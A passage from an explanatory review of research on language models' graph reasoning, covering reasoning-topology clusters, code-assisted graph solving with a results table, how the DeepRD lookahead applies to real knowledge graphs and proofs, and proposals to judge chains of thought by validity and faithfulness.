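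The models had the same information in both arrangements, so the difference must come from having that information while reading the edges. But the old chains of thought also state the question, which Zou and Tang kept at the end of every prompt, so part of the improvement may come just from knowing which node to look for. Either way, a low score on GraphWalks doesn't prove that a model can't do the task.

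### Graphs drawn from the reasoning itself

Other researchers build a graph from the model's reasoning instead of putting one in the prompt. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) took a model's hidden states (its internal vectors) at each step of a written solution to a mathematics problem. They grouped similar vectors into clusters, used the clusters as nodes, and linked the clusters of consecutive steps. A cycle means that a later step returned to a cluster that earlier steps had left. The diameter measures how far apart the visited clusters are.

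Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had reasoning graphs with larger diameters and significantly more cycles, about five per problem, than the models they were based on. Diameter and number of cycles both tended to increase with the difficulty of the problem and were associated with higher accuracy. Fine-tuning on better examples increased both diameter and accuracy.

These results don't identify an algorithm. A longer chain of thought has more chances to return to an earlier cluster, so the number of cycles may partly reflect length. The nodes also depend on how many clusters the researchers choose. When Wang and colleagues built training walks from clustered solution steps, doubling the number of clusters removed the benefit for one model. Most importantly, a cycle could be a useful check, a return from a dead end or plain repetition. Cycles were associated with success in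 the mathematics problems but with failure in LLM-WikiRace, where models that revisited pages usually lost the harder games.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by changing the reasoning and observing the effect, as Brinkmann and colleagues did when they swapped parts of a small model's computation. One test would be to remove the text that forms a cycle and let the model continue. Researchers could also compare the clusters with the nodes of a known graph to see whether returning to a cluster corresponds to backtracking in the task.

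### Solving the problems with code

A model that can run code doesn't need to follow hundreds of edges itself. Zhang and colleagues let three models write and run programs for three of their tasks. For graphs of 121 to 160 nodes, the table shows the percentage of problems where the model's most frequent answer was right, without and with code.

| Task | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
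| Heaviest three linked nodes | 42 → 88 | 83 → 88 | 70 → 99 |
| Nodes within k hops | 10 → 97 | 33 → 100 | 13 → 100 |
| Cheapest connection of all nodes | 0 → 84 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 100 |

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, argue that tests without code therefore measure the wrong ability, because a model should design an algorithm and leave a computer to run it. Their system has a model restate the problem without its data, write a program that extracts the data, design an algorithm and turn it into code. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, this raised accuracy from 41.4 to 99.3 percent on NLGraph and from 35.1 to 97.5 percent on GraphArena, another collection of standard graph problems.

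They then collected 239 harder problems from programming competitions, most of which can't be solved directly with a standard algorithm. GPT-4o-mini scored 14.3 percent on these by itself and 33.7 percent with the new system. The score rose considerably when stronger reasoning models designed the algorithm, which suggests that algorithm design was now the main obstacle.

Rameshkumar and colleagues anticipated the objection and say their sentence problems are harder to solve with a program. That is doubtful, because the sentences follow a few fixed patterns that a program could extract. The failures on DeepRD are irrelevant to whether an AI system with tools can find a path in a listed graph. They still matter for problems that a model can't easily convert into data, and for choosing what to do next when no program can make that choice.

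### How often real problems are this hard

Real tasks seldom come with a list of edges, so a score on a graph benchmark is useful only if it also predicts performance on other tasks. Across models, GrAlgoBench scores correlated at 0.77 with scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at 0.60 with scores on LongBench-v2, a test that uses long documents. But stronger models tend to do better on all kinds of tests, so these correlations don't show that the benchmarks measure the same skill.

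Rameshkumar and colleagues computed the lookahead between pairs of nodes in large real graphs. In a knowledge graph based on Wikidata, 99% of pairs had a lookahead of 100 or less, which was within the range that the reasoning models could handle. The number of branches was more of a problem, since some nodes had thousands of edges. This comparison treats every pair of nodes as a question, though few people would ask about a random pair. It also assumes that the relevant part of the graph is already in the model's prompt, but in practice, finding that part requires a separate search.

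For mathematical proofs, they used the number of lines in place of lookahead, because a proof can always take a wrong turn that never ends. From x = y, for example, one can derive xz = yz for any z. Lookahead therefore depends only on the length of the correct proof. Half the proofs in their collection had more than about 16 lines and a quarter had more than about 32, the range in which accuracy on DeepRD's sentences collapsed.

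Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 99.8 percent on the proof problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad at medium effort and above. If the comparison were sound, reasoning models should fail at many ordinary proofs. Mythos 5 is much newer than the models tested on DeepRD, so better search could explain part of the difference. But mathematicians don't consider every possible deduction, and a model that has learned which steps are promising needn't either. DeepRD's invented words remove this kind of guidance, which makes the test cleaner but less like real mathematics.

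Rameshkumar and colleagues also altered single lines in real proofs and asked models to find the error. Accuracy dropped sharply on long proofs. But the models also reported errors in unaltered long proofs, partly because the collection contains noisy text, so this test provides little evidence about search.

### Judging the search as well as the answer

A model can guess the next step of a DeepRD proof correctly, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it searched. Nwadike and colleagues, writing in May 2026, argue that this is a general weakness of reasoning benchmarks. They define reasoning as a kind of search, and a model may reach an answer without it, through memorization (reproducing text it has seen) or through learned associations, which they call comprehension. The same question can therefore test different abilities in different models. A model may need reasoning to solve the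 fourth school mathematics problem it has ever seen, but only a familiar pattern to solve the 10,001st.

They therefore propose judging the written steps by validity and faithfulness. A chain of thought is valid if each step follows from earlier ones, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Graph tasks are well suited to checking validity because a program can verify that every edge in the chain exists, that the model has listed all the neighbours of each node it describes as explored, and that it returns to an unexplored branch after a dead end. Such a check would have found most of the errors that Rameshkumar and colleagues identified by hand, and would show whether a wrong answer came from a missed edge or an unexplored branch.

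Faithfulness is harder to establish. In the multiplication experiments by Dziri and colleagues, many correct answers followed written steps that contained errors, so those steps can't fully explain the answers. A valid chain could likewise accompany an answer the model reached in another way. Researchers can't apply either test to a chain of thought they can't see. Rameshkumar and colleagues could read R1's reasoning, but OpenAI didn't release the reasoning of o3 or o3-mini, so the researchers could judge those models only by their answers.
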